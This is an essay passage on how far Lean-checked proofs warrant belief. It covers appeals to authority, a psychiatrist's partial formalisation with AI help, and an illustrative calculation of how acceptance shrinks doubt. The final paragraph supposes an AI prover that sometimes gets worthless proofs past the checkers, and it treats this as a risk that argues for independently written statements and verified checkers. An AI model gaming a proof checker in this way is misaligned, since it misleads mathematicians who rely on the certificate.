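Their argument lets people rely on a checker only while they have no particular reason to think it faulty. This condition became important in 2026 because the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture gave people such a reason. The verified checkers that followed largely removed that reason.

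Benjamin Friedman, in his essay on Proofs and Prompts, says he believes claims that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He follows Descartes in accepting nothing until he has convinced himself of it. In an example he borrows from Bessis, anyone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points soon sees that it can't. The failed attempt to refute the claim convinces them. Friedman agrees that Lean mechanises this sort of scepticism, because it rejects every step that the author has not justified. But the mathematician takes no part in the questioning and doesn't gain a clearer picture.

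Hardly anyone meets Friedman's standard for most of the mathematics they use, which they take on trust from authors and journals. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis themselves remarked that "only a tiny fraction" of published theorems come to be understood and believed by any sizable group of mathematicians (quoted in Koenig 2014, *Social Processes and the Design of Programming Languages*). If believing Lean is an appeal to authority, then so is believing nearly all other published mathematics.

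The authority of mathematicians is also less reliable than it seems. De Toffoli describes Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, which mathematicians accepted for eleven years before someone found a serious gap. The theorem is true, but Kempe had not proved it. She still considers his belief justified, since he had a careful argument and his colleagues had accepted it.

Relying on Lean also differs from taking an expert's word, because anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the check. After Sutherland reported that con-leche had accepted Alpöge's proof, others could run the same program on the same file to see whether he was right. Another person could test Brian Conrad's opinion that Masullo's draft looked good so far only by spending months on the draft.

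Most people will never run the check themselves, so they rely on testimony from Sutherland, Rubinstein and the Lean community. That testimony reports a simple public fact, and any doubter could expose it within hours if it were false, so it is much safer to trust than a referee's opinion of a long argument. Fukui describes trust as moving from people's judgement of a proof to the formal statement, the library of definitions and a small kernel. People still have to judge the statement and the definitions themselves or trust someone else's judgement.

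### What Fukui learned from a proof that failed

DeMillo and Lipton expect mathematicians to learn nothing from an unfinished formal proof, because no one can read it. Fukui's attempt to prove that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers is a counterexample. He had never written any Lean, but with help from AI agents he found out exactly what his manuscript lacked.

In a magic square, every row, column and diagonal has the same sum. Fukui's argument was an induction on k, the number of different primes dividing the entries that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 (such as 5, 13 and 17). Lean accepted the cases up to k = 2. The k = 2 case used an elliptic curve that has only finitely many points with rational coordinates. The step from each k to the next failed because the manuscript assumed that a polynomial that is not the square of another polynomial never takes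 a square value.

Fukui allowed himself only Lean's three standard axioms, so he made the missing claim a hypothesis of the theorem rather than adding it as an axiom. Lean then confirmed that if the claim holds, no such magic square exists. Mathematicians who want to judge the argument can now start by asking whether that one precise claim is true, instead of searching sixty pages for a mistake.

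The journal's reviewer had already said that the proof was very unlikely to be right. This was a sensible forecast based on many earlier failures, but it gave Fukui nothing to work on. The formalisation would have helped him whether it succeeded or failed, and its outcome did not depend on his being a psychiatrist with no standing in mathematics.

It helped because he followed his own manuscript instead of letting an AI system find any proof of the theorem. But this is one author's account of his experience, so it shows what someone can learn from attempting a certificate, not how often that happens.

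### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows how much Lean's acceptance of a proof should change a person's belief in the theorem. The numbers below are illustrative. Let e be the chance that an accepted certificate does not bear on the theorem as worded, either because the formal statement says something else or because the checkers have accepted a false proof. Let q be the chance that the theorem is true in that event. If the certificate does bear on the theorem, the theorem is true. The belief after acceptance is therefore

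(1 − e) + e · q.

If a new theorem has a 70 per cent chance of being true when its certificate is irrelevant, then q = 0.7. Someone who has not compared the code with the paper could reasonably base a guess for e on Buzzard's count of the October theorems, in which the code for about 38 of 290 did not state the paper's main theorem. Then e is about 0.13, and the formula gives 0.96. About 11 of the 38 theorems that the code did not state would be false.

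Now suppose that a competent person has checked the statement and its definitions, and several up-to-date checkers have accepted the proof. If this brings e down to 0.001, belief rises to 0.9997. The table also includes a theorem that people already believed at 0.9999, and it assumes that q equals the belief before the check:

| | Belief before | e | Belief after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New theorem, statement unchecked | 0.7 | 38/290 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
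| New theorem, statement checked | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.9997 | 0.2997 |
| Theorem already accepted | 0.9999 | 0.001 | 0.9999999 | Just under 0.0001 |

On this assumption, acceptance multiplies a person's remaining doubt by e. An unread proof with an unchecked statement still cuts the doubt from 30 per cent to about 4 per cent. Checking the statement cuts it to 0.03 per cent, about 130 times smaller. The check also makes a person's starting confidence matter much less. Someone who began at 0.5 instead of 0.7 would end at 0.93 without the check and at 0.9995 with it.

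If mathematicians are already 99.99 per cent sure of a theorem, a formal proof can add at most 0.01 percentage points to their confidence. A small gain may still be worth having. Scholze asked for a check of his liquid theorem when he was already 99.9 per cent sure of it and could gain at most 0.1 percentage points.

In practice q may be lower than the earlier belief. A company that publishes code only for a corollary may have tried and failed to formalise the main theorem, which would be a reason to doubt the theorem. It is less worrying if the formalisation is just unfinished, as Buzzard suspects for some of the October papers.

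The formula covers only whether the theorem is true, not whether the written argument is sound or how well anyone understands it. Someone whose belief in the theorem rises from 0.7 to 0.9997 may be no better able to explain why it holds.

It also treats e as a fixed number, which is wrong for a prover that looks for faults. Suppose an AI system gets a worthless proof past the checks in 1 attempt out of 10,000, whatever the problem. On easy problems it finds a real proof in half of its attempts, so about 1 accepted proof in 5,000 is worthless. On very hard problems it finds a real proof in 1 attempt out of 1,000, so 1 accepted proof in 11 is worthless. With the same checks, e is about 450 times larger for the hard problems. Statements that other people wrote in advance and checkers that come with a correctness proof are therefore most valuable for famous conjectures, where real proofs are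 rarest.
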